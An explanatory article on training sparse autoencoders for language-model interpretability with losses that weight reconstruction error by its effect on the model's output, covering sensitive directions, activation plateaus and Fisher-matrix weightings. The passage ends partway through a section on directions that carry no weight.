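# Training sparse autoencoders with downstream-aware objectives: weighting reconstruction error by its effect on the model

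## What does a sparse autoencoder learn, and what does its loss ignore?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that people can interpret. The standard training objective rewards an SAE for copying the signals closely while using only a few parts at a time. It penalizes errors only by their size, although some small errors change the language model's output much more than some large ones. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed objectives that weight each error by its effect on the model.

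### The autoencoder and its loss

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for the token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many of these experiments use, the activation passed between layers has 768 numbers.

Individual activations in a neural network are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script") than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy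 Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in small networks that this works when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because they then rarely interfere with each other.

The purpose of an SAE is to recover the separate features from the mixture. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer vector z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

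z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent. The latent's row in E determines when it is active, and its column in D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D form the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than the activation has dimensions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) used 46,080 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used up to 16 million for GPT-4.

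Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activations, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, nearly every latent could be slightly active on every token, which would make the decomposition useless as an explanation.

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also grows with the strength of each one, so it shrinks every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using an older activation function, TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, with no sparsity penalty. Researchers can set the sparsity directly by choosing k, and in the tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK SAEs also reconstructed activations better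 than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents.

Neither version contains a term for anything downstream, meaning in the layers after the SAE's. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) describes the objective as involving only one layer's activations, not the computations that produce or use them.

### How researchers measure an SAE

The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared error averaged over many tokens. Papers often report a normalised version (NMSE), but they define it differently. Gao and colleagues divide the MSE by the error from always predicting the mean activation. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, without squaring either. An error one tenth as long as the activation has an NMSE of 0.1 under the second definition and, if the mean activation is near zero, about 0.01 under the first.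 Explained variance is one minus the first kind of NMSE. L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active per token.

To measure how reconstruction errors affect the model, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. The loss increase is the resulting rise in next-token cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token. GPT-2 small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 on Braun and colleagues' evaluation text, and one of their standard SAEs, with about 69 latents active per token, raised it by 0.145. KL divergence compares the model's output distributions with and without the replacement over the whole vocabulary, so it also reflects changes in the probabilities of other tokens.

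Many papers rescale the loss increase into a "loss recovered" score. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, defines it as (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H is the model's ordinary loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Setting the activation to zero ruins the model, so high scores are easy to get. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% on this kind of measure, but with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

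Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. These dead latents waste capacity, and without countermeasures they made up as much as 90% of the dictionary in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, while Braun and colleagues use a threshold of 500,000.

Fidelity and sparsity pull against each other, so a single SAE says little about a training method. Researchers train several at different values of λ or k and plot the results as a curve. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives these figures for SAEs with 131,072 latents on a four-layer model:

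| λ | L0 | NMSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

Researchers call a new method a Pareto improvement if it gives lower error than the old one at every L0. Even a perfect sparsity–fidelity curve would prove little by itself, and Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct everything with one active latent per token, by having a latent for every possible activation, and nobody would learn anything from it.

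### Two features and one free latent

Suppose an SAE has room for one more latent, and either of two features could fill it. Their directions are perpendicular, and they are active equally often. Each affects one logit, the score the model gives a candidate next token before turning scores into probabilities.

| | Size | Logit shift per unit | Squared error if dropped | Logit shift if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
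| Feature A | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Feature B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Dropping A changes the odds of the token by a factor of about 1.1, and dropping B changes them by a factor of about 7.4. But dropping A adds a hundred times as much squared error as dropping B, so training on MSE keeps A unless B is active more than a hundred times as often. If the loss instead multiplied each error by its effect per unit before squaring, dropping A would add 0.01 to the loss and dropping B would add 4.

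The numbers are invented, but a 200-fold difference in effect per unit is plausible. Olmo and colleagues measured differences of up to three orders of magnitude between directions. Some real directions also resemble feature A. Braun and colleagues studied the direction along which activations vary most before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. At every position after the first token, they replaced the activation's component along this direction with one taken from other text. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions they tried. Their standard SAE still reproduced the direction faithfully. It also had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from the direction, compared with two such latents in an SAE they had trained on the model's output.

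A large component can dominate the loss even when it matters to the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance of middle-layer activations along a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. They then trained SAEs on activations without the direction and added it back to the output. At the same sparsity, these SAEs degraded the models by up to 44% less. The huge component is useful to the model, since earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite found that removing the weights behind such values can severely damage a model. But it took up latents that were needed to represent the rest of the activation.

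### Why limited capacity matters

The order in which a loss ranks features matters only when the SAE can't learn them all. With room for both features, an SAE trained on MSE would learn B as well, because doing so would still remove an error of 1. Braun and colleagues argue more generally that if a network used a small, finite set of features, an SAE would find them all and minimising MSE would do no harm.

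In practice, an SAE misses some features because its dictionary has a fixed size and L0 limits how many latents can describe any one token. Nobody knows how many features a large model has, and a bigger dictionary does not necessarily capture the missing ones, because the extra latents often split a feature that the SAE already has. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found separate latents for the word "by" in contexts such as "led by", "stop by" and "Directed by". When they enlarged the dictionary of their standard SAEs from 60 to 100 times the width of the activation, the trade-off between L0 and loss increase did not noticeably improve.

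In a toy experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a small network had to pass 32 features through 8 dimensions, and its loss multiplied the error on each feature by a fixed importance. The trained network lost the 10 least important features completely and represented the other 22 well. Elhage and colleagues had used the same importance-weighted loss in their toy models, reasoning that some features help a network with its task more than others. The standard SAE loss has no importance weights, and in effect weights each feature by its squared size and frequency instead.

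MSE is still a reasonable guide overall. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, KL divergence and the increase in the model's loss both followed a clean power law in MSE. So among SAEs of the same kind, the one with lower MSE usually disturbs the model less. The objection to MSE is about which features an SAE leaves out at a given size and sparsity.

### The dataset or the network

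An activation depends on both the text and what the network does with it. Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE trained only on activations could in theory learn structure in the training text that is irrelevant to the network's function. Braun and colleagues take this possibility more seriously and give it as a main reason for changing the objective.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the latents with automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent from examples, and the score measures how well a language model can use that description to predict where the latent is active. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Random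 networks have learned nothing, so a good score cannot by itself show that a latent reflects learned computation. However, latents in later layers depended less on single tokens in the trained models, a pattern that was absent in the random ones.

However, there is evidence that standard latents affect the model's output. In preliminary experiments on a four-layer model, Anthropic set the activations of individual latents to zero or doubled them, and the model's loss changed more than chance would predict. This leaves open whether an SAE finds the features that affect the output most.

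### Better reconstructions and different features

A changed objective might produce reconstructions that disturb the model less, and it might also produce latents that match different features. In the two-feature example, both happen when a latent for B replaces the latent for A, but the first can happen without the second. Suppose a TopK SAE has latents for both features but can activate only one of them on a given token, and it activates the latent for A, the larger feature. A new rule for choosing latents could select the one for B instead, which would keep the model's output closer to the original without any change to the dictionary.

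Loss increase and KL divergence at a fixed L0 are good measures of how well an SAE preserves the model's behaviour. But an SAE trained to reduce one of these quantities should score well on it, so a good score is weak evidence that its features are better. Bricken and colleagues left downstream effects out of training, so they could use them afterwards as an independent check on the latents. An objective that includes those effects gives up part of that check. Braun and colleagues argue that an explanation is better if it accounts for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a reasonable case for training SAEs to preserve the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that doing so produces better features.

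An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

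The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers evaluate SAEs with substitute metrics, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the usual ones noisy. When he compared four variants of one SAE design with three random seeds each, he could confidently tell the variants apart with only seven of 34 metrics, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

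Dictionaries are hard to compare directly because SAEs differ from run to run even when the objective stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the runs shared just 30% of their latents. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs. A new objective has changed the features only if the difference between its dictionary and the old one is larger than the difference between two runs of the old objective.

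## How unequally does a model react to errors in different directions?

A model's sensitivity along a direction is how much its output changes per unit change in the activation along that direction. Researchers measure it by adding a vector of known length and direction to an activation, running the remaining layers, and comparing the new output with the original. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and use GPT-2 small. More recent ones cover models with up to 9 billion parameters.

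### Length is a weak guide to damage

Olmo and colleagues added random vectors, with every direction equally likely, to activations in GPT-2 and recorded how much the next-token cross-entropy changed. The rank correlation between a vector's length and the change in cross-entropy was generally weak, even though the longest vectors in each batch were about 14 times as long as the shortest.

A second predictor uses the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activation. The gradient gives the slope of the loss in every direction, so a small error e changes the loss by roughly g·e. The absolute value |g·e| is large when e is long and points along the gradient, and it is zero when e is at right angles to the gradient, however long e is. This estimate correlated better with the real change in loss than the length of e did, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. The differences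 of up to three orders of magnitude mentioned above come from the same tests.

Calculus guarantees that the gradient predicts an error's effect on the loss only when the error is small enough. The gradient still worked at the sizes typical of SAE errors, which Olmo and colleagues place at the lower end of the range they tested. The comparison may exaggerate the role of direction, though, because it pools many different tokens, and the loss on some tokens may be more sensitive to errors in any direction. The gradient also picks up that variation between tokens, which the error's length can't capture.

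Olmo and colleagues also measured the slope of the loss along the difference between two real activations. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a combination of feature directions. From layer 3 onwards, slopes along these differences were clearly higher than along random directions, including random directions adjusted to match the covariance of real activations. They concluded that outputs are especially sensitive to features, which is why they brought gradients into SAE training. But each difference mixes many features, so the experiment doesn't show that outputs are especially sensitive to any single one.

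### SAE errors compared with random errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee found that the errors of an SAE, which don't point in random directions, harm GPT-2 small more than random errors of the same length. Gurnee replaced each activation either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstruction raised KL divergence and loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage was not the cause, because shortening the activations to the length of their reconstructions had almost no effect. Gurnee called the errors pathological because the SAE, though trained to minimise distance, seemed to land on unusually harmful points for the distance it achieved.

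The size of this gap depends on which random vectors are used for comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others, while an isotropic vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions, including ones that may hardly matter. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with two tougher baselines: the difference between two real activations from other text, and the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the covariance of real ones. They confirmed Gurnee's gap for isotropic vectors, but most of it closed with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors and covariance-matched vectors of equal length produced nearly the same KL divergence. The match was looser at some other layers, so some of the gap remains.

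This weakens the idea that training on MSE steers errors towards especially harmful directions. It also confirms that direction matters, since isotropic and covariance-matched vectors of the same length had clearly different effects. However, it suggests that GPT-2 is on average more sensitive along directions in which activations vary more, and training an SAE on MSE already reduces error mainly along those directions. In the models with massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, for instance, the dominant direction accounted for less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error. So the directions that MSE training favours partly overlap with those to which the model is most sensitive. An exception is the high-variance direction that Braun and colleagues found before layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which had almost no effect on the output.

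Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied newer SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation, which splits each error into a predictable part and a remainder. An SAE trained on the remainder reconstructed its target less well, and learned less interpretable latents, than one trained on the predictable part. But when they inserted each part into the model separately, each raised the cross-entropy in proportion to its length. Length was therefore a good guide to damage for these two broad components, though individual directions within each could still differ a great deal in their effect.

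### Removing a feature and doubling it

If a latent matches something the model uses, changing it should affect the output more than an arbitrary change of the same size. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in April 2024, in the preliminary experiment mentioned above, by zeroing or doubling each latent on tokens where it was active and comparing the effect with that of other perturbations of the same size. Changing the latents generally had the larger effect, but Lindsey noted that isotropic vectors are a weak control. Lee and Heimersheim later found the same problem in Gurnee's comparison.

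Setting a latent to zero subtracts its contribution from the activation, and doubling the latent adds that contribution again. The two changes are equal in size and opposite in direction, but zeroing did far more harm. Lee and Heimersheim found a similar asymmetry in GPT-2 small, where perturbations that subtracted some of the original activation changed the output more than those that didn't.

A loss that weights errors by direction can miss this asymmetry, because a weight based on the absolute or squared slope penalizes an error and its opposite equally. When an SAE leaves out an active feature, the reconstruction is the activation with that feature removed, so omissions resemble the more damaging half of Lindsey's experiment.

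### Activation plateaus

Sensitivity also changes with distance. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations after the first layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and then it rose. They call the flat region an activation plateau. When they started from artificial points drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, the output began to change at once.

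A 40-degree rotation moves an activation by about two thirds of its length. If the mean activation is near zero, an SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained makes errors roughly a third as long as the activation. The smaller size of these errors is only weak evidence that most of them are harmless, because Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed only the last token of each text, while an SAE replaces the activation at every token.

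Heimersheim and Mendel's explanation is based on superposition. When feature directions overlap, each active feature produces a small spurious signal along many others, and a network that computes with these features has to suppress this noise. A small random perturbation adds more noise of the same kind, which later layers can also suppress until it becomes too large. Heimersheim and Mendel also offer a more mundane explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it would never produce itself.

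Plateaus also occur in larger models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and moved an early activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on an unrelated one. Typically the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, changed abruptly partway, and then settled near that of the second. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while in untrained models the output changed almost linearly. It also changed almost linearly between very similar prompts, such as two that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lay in the same stable region. They had seen similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, but Ferreira da Silva and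 Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, as reported in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

A gradient gives only the slope at the activation, so plateaus can make it misleading. In the middle of a plateau, the slope is close to zero in every direction, so two errors may look equally harmless by the gradient even when one is long enough to reach the edge. At the edge, the slope is steep, and a straight-line estimate can overestimate the change because the output soon levels off again. This is consistent with Olmo and colleagues' finding that the gradient worked best for small perturbations and in later layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus are less pronounced when fewer layers lie between the perturbation and the point of measurement.

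*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations by swapping each active latent for one that is active about equally often, and found that they had much weaker plateaus than real activations. Choosing replacements that also preserved the angles between latents helped, but the plateaus remained weaker. The model's response to a latent therefore depends partly on which other latents accompany it, and a single sensitivity score for each latent would not capture this.

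Giglemiani and colleagues also measured how far an activation had to move before the output changed fastest. The average distance was about 21 towards another real activation and 26 towards a covariance-matched random one, compared with a typical activation length of 56. Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the same difference and took it as a sign that the model responds more readily to features. But both experiments moved the activation from its starting value towards the target, which subtracts some of the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim instead used differences between two other activations, real and covariance-matched directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the earlier report that this baseline problem might largely explain its result on sensitive directions. Lee and Heimersheim's result also seems at odds with Olmo and colleagues' finding that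 slopes are higher along real differences, although Olmo and colleagues measured the slope of the loss at a point, while Lee and Heimersheim measured KL divergence over a distance.

### Single directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to separate features from other sensitive directions in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated early activations and measured the response near the end of the model. Measured by KL divergence, the models responded up to about 70 times as strongly to the most sensitive directions as to the least sensitive.

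Their main test compares a pair of directions with mixtures of the two. If the model has some special mechanism for each feature, it should respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally long push split between two. They modelled the response to an error with components e₁ and e₂ along the two directions as a function of

w₁|e₁|ᵖ + w₂|e₂|ᵖ

where w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities of the two directions, and estimated the exponent p from the size of perturbation needed to reach a fixed response. With p = 2 and equal sensitivities, only the total length of the error matters, and an even mixture has the same effect as either direction alone. With a larger p, the mixture has to be longer by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to have that effect.

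There were three kinds of candidate feature. The first was contrastive directions, which are average differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second was directions found by MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large downstream effect. The third was the decoder directions of the most active latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. The controls were random directions, averaged differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

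| Directions | Mean p | Extra length an even mixture needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | under 1% |

The candidates scored higher than the controls, and the contrastive result held in all six models, but the effect is small. It could be larger for the true features, because probably none of the candidates matches them exactly. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, equivalent to 12–15% extra length. It fell towards 2 as the tested directions rotated away from them.

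These exponents matter for weighted losses because the simplest sensitivity-weighted loss is the case p = 2. It scores an error e as e'Me, where the matrix M penalizes errors in some directions more than in others. M has at most as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, and under superposition there are more features than that. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out, a quadratic score therefore can't rank every feature above the mixtures of features. It can still capture coarse differences in sensitivity between directions, but the SAE's sparsity constraint has to separate one feature from another.

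### Sensitive directions need not be features

A model can also be sensitive to errors in a direction by one measure of damage but not by another. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares two ways of moving an activation by the same distance: rotating it and rescaling it. For the smallest shift, rotation raised the loss by 0.368, 42.9 times as much as rescaling did, but for large shifts the ratio was only 1.69. Some of this difference comes from the architecture, since most transformers normalise an activation's length before each layer. But rescaling did much more damage than rotation on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Weighting reconstruction error by its effect on next-token cross-entropy would therefore penalise rescaling errors less, relative to rotation errors,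 than weighting it by its effect on grammatical accuracy.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also finds that models are more sensitive to an activation's direction than to its magnitude. In its experiments on generated text, most perturbations that changed the output produced a different but coherent continuation, and only about 2–3% of the changed outputs were real failures. Even a large change in output therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped working properly, and KL divergence does not distinguish coherent changes from failures.

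MSE is therefore a poor measure of output change for individual errors, since two errors of the same length can have very different effects. This is compatible with the smooth relationship that Gao and colleagues found between MSE and KL divergence, because they compared whole SAEs of one kind, and averaging over many tokens and directions hides the differences. A loss that accounts for sensitivity could improve on MSE by moving errors into directions where they change the output less.

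Weighting reconstruction error by sensitivity would improve the learned features only if sensitive directions tend to be features, and there is little evidence that they do. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponent p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that p > 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient. Conversely, a real feature may have little effect on the output in most text, for example if the model computes it everywhere but needs it only occasionally. With limited room in the dictionary, an SAE trained on a sensitivity-weighted loss could drop such a feature sooner than a standard SAE would.

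## How can sensitivity be written into the reconstruction error?

A sensitivity-weighted loss replaces ‖e‖², the squared length of the reconstruction error e, with

e'Me

where M is a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the activation, and the prime turns e from a column into a row. When M is the identity matrix I, this is the ordinary squared error. Any other M that is symmetric and never gives a negative cost has a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … with weights λ₁, λ₂, …, such that

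e'Me = λ₁(u₁·e)² + λ₂(u₂·e)² + …

An error along u₁ counts λ₁ times as much as it would under MSE. These weights can be very unequal because they depend on the square of the model's response. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, give the example of an output layer that multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. An error along the first direction then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error in the logits as an equal error along the second.

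Changing M leaves the encoder, the decoder and the sparsity rule as they were. Since M can always be written as A'A for some matrix A, the new loss is the ordinary squared error between Ax and Ax̂. Training a standard SAE on Ax can give a different result because, as Xiao and Wilson point out, the encoder still receives the original inputs when only the loss is reweighted.

### From KL divergence to a matrix

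One way to choose M is to ask how much an error changes the model's output distribution. Let p be the model's original probabilities for the next token, and let d be the change in the logits when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is exactly

KL = log E[exp(d)] − E[d]

where E averages over the vocabulary and weights each token by its original probability. For small d, the first term is approximately E[d] + ½Var(d). The E[d] parts cancel, which leaves half the variance of the logit change, the form given in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026). The first-order term had to vanish, because KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when there is no error, so its slope there is zero.

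The next step is to write d in terms of the error. The Jacobian J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the activation, so an error e changes the logits by about −Je. The variance of that change under p gives

KL ≈ ½e'Me, with M = J'(diag(p) − pp')J

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This M is the Fisher information matrix of the output distribution with respect to the activation. It needs only first derivatives of the network, even though KL is a second-order quantity. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, explain that the network's own curvature drops out because the gradient of KL is zero at the original activation. M is therefore the exact second derivative at that point, and the approximation lies only in using it for errors that are not tiny.

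Some evidence suggests that M describes real models well enough to be useful. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used M for steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. They wanted to change verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", while disturbing other predictions as little as possible, so they chose the vector with the smallest e'Me for a given change in the verb. Compared with a version that treats all directions equally, this lowered the KL divergence over unrelated tokens by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The results for the two larger models come from early and middle layers.

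### Where the approximation fails

In the earlier example, feature A has size 10 and shifts a logit by 0.01 per unit, while feature B has size 1 and shifts it by 2 per unit. To apply the formula, suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and both features act on the logit of the same token. A shift of δ in that logit has variance p(1 − p)δ², so the approximate KL divergence is δ²/8. This is 0.00125 for dropping A and 0.5 for dropping B. Dropping B therefore produces 400 times as much error as dropping A under the approximate KL, whereas dropping A produced 100 times as much error as dropping B under MSE.

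The approximation is nearly exact for A. For B, the true KL divergence is 0.434, so the formula is about 15% too high, and the gap grows quickly with the size of the error. For a shift of 10, the formula gives 12.5, while the true divergence is 4.3.

The formula's estimate can also be far too low. If the model gives a token a probability of 99.9% and an error lowers its logit by 10, the probability falls to about 4%. The true KL divergence is 3.1, but the formula gives 0.05, because p(1 − p) is tiny when the model is confident. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that neither the estimate nor the true divergence bounds the other in general. Training an SAE with this M would put little penalty on errors where the model is confident, including errors large enough to overturn its prediction.

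Activation plateaus add another source of error, because J can change between the activation and its reconstruction. In steering, Wang and colleagues handle this by moving the activation in several steps and recomputing M after each one. An SAE loss that uses M only at the original activation doesn't correct for this change.

### Sampled tokens and the observed token

The same matrix also follows from loss gradients. If the next token is y, the cross-entropy is −log p(y), and its gradient with respect to the activation is

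g_y = J'(p − o_y)

where o_y has a 1 in the position for token y and zeros elsewhere. Now draw y at random from the model's own distribution p. The average of o_y is p, so the average gradient is zero. The covariance of o_y is diag(p) − pp', so the average of g_y g_y' is J'(diag(p) − pp')J, which is M again. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, define the Fisher matrix in this way.

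M usually gives weight to many directions, because an error can change the relative probabilities of many tokens. Training text supplies only one actual next token, t. Replacing M with g_t g_t' gives the loss (g_t·e)², which penalises only the part of the error that lies along g_t.

The observed gradient also depends on how surprising the token was. With two candidate tokens and a probability of 0.9 for the first, M is 0.09ww', where w lists the effect of each feature on the logit. The observed gradient gives 0.01ww' if the first token comes next, which is nine times too small, and 0.81ww' if the second does, which is nine times too large. These average to 0.09ww' if the model's probabilities are correct, so the two methods can produce similar average matrices over a large body of text. But the observed gradient gives the most weight to the individual tokens that the model predicted badly.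 The gradient penalty that Anthropic proposed in 2024 uses the observed token.

Sampling avoids the need to build the matrix M. One y drawn from the model and one backward pass give a gradient g_y, and (g_y·e)² equals e'Me on average. An activation in a transformer also affects predictions at later positions. To include these effects, one can draw a token independently at every position, add up the losses, and run a single backward pass. The cross terms between positions average to zero, so the result is an unbiased estimate of each activation's total effect on later predictions. The estimate is noisy because each draw penalises only one direction, but SAE training already averages over many tokens.

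### Four objectives and their matrices

Several objectives that look different correspond to different choices of M. The loss values below are for the two-token example at p = 0.5. g is the gradient for the observed token.

| Objective | M | Cost of dropping A | Cost of dropping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MSE | I | 100 | 1 |
| Squared logit error | J'J | 0.01 | 4 |
| Squared gradient penalty | gg' | 0.0025 | 1 |
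| KL divergence, approximately | ½J'(diag(p) − pp')J | 0.00125 | 0.5 |

The measures in the last three rows all penalise dropping B 400 times as much as dropping A, because with two tokens the output distribution can change in only one way. With a real vocabulary, the measures can differ. Squared logit error weights every token's logit equally, however improbable the token. If a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit shifts by 2, that adds 4 to the squared logit error but only a few millionths to the KL divergence. Squared logit error also penalises adding the same amount to every logit, even though this doesn't change the probabilities. Xiao and Wilson avoid this penalty by subtracting the mean logit first.

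The table covers only squared penalties. Anthropic's proposal uses the absolute value |g·e|, which ranks individual errors in the same order as (g·e)² but gives relatively less weight to the largest ones. Training through the rest of the model can use the KL divergence itself instead of an approximation, but it requires running the later layers at every step.

### One matrix per token, or one for all

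J and p differ from token to token, so strictly speaking every token has its own M. For GPT-2 small, each M would have about 590,000 entries, compared with 768 for the activation itself. According to Liu and colleagues, computing a full Jacobian takes as many backward passes as the activation has dimensions. Wang and colleagues found this infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters, so they developed an approximation that takes a few hundred partial forward passes per case. That is practical for steering a few hundred examples, but SAE training involves far more, between 400 and 800 million activations under Anthropic's default settings in 2024.

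Averaging M over a sample of tokens takes much less compute, because researchers would compute the matrix once and the loss would need only one extra matrix multiplication per activation. However, the average can be a very poor match for individual inputs.

The clearest example comes from particle physics. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a transformer that processes data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in an activation with 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses it to predict where the neutrino came from. They computed

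M = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ'Jᵢ

over n = 8,000 events, where Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the predicted direction for event i. This is an averaged version of the second row of the table, with the predicted direction in place of the logits. They used it to analyse the model, not to train SAEs.

A single axis accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity, and it was stable: the axis computed from separate data was only 5.6 degrees away. But within individual events, it accounted for a median of 0% of the sensitivity and a mean of 14.9%. The direction head barely responded to small changes on most events, so the minority of events where it did respond dominated the average. An SAE trained with this M would mostly protect that minority. Averaging worked much better for a second head, which estimates how wrong the predicted direction is. Its leading axis accounted for 78% of the total sensitivity and a median of 77%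 within individual events.

The neutrino result arises because these matrices weight inputs as well as directions. In the two-token example, a prediction at p = 0.5 gets about 25 times as much weight as one at p = 0.99. Parisini and colleagues deliberately use this property by averaging M only over inputs near a classifier's decision boundary, where it is most informative, to compare SAE directions with human-defined concepts. For an SAE meant to describe the model on all kinds of text, the extra weight on uncertain predictions may be unwelcome. Dividing each token's M by its trace (the sum of its weights) would give every token the same total weight while preserving the relative weights of directions within each token.

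Neither version fully accounts for how errors at different positions in a text can reinforce or cancel each other when a later token depends on both. Capturing this would require a much larger matrix, with entries linking every pair of positions.

### Directions with no weight

M gives no weight to directions that have no first-order effect on the output. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, describe changes along these directions as invisible to the output. For example, most transformers normalise the last layer's activation before computing the logits, so changing its length has practically no effect.

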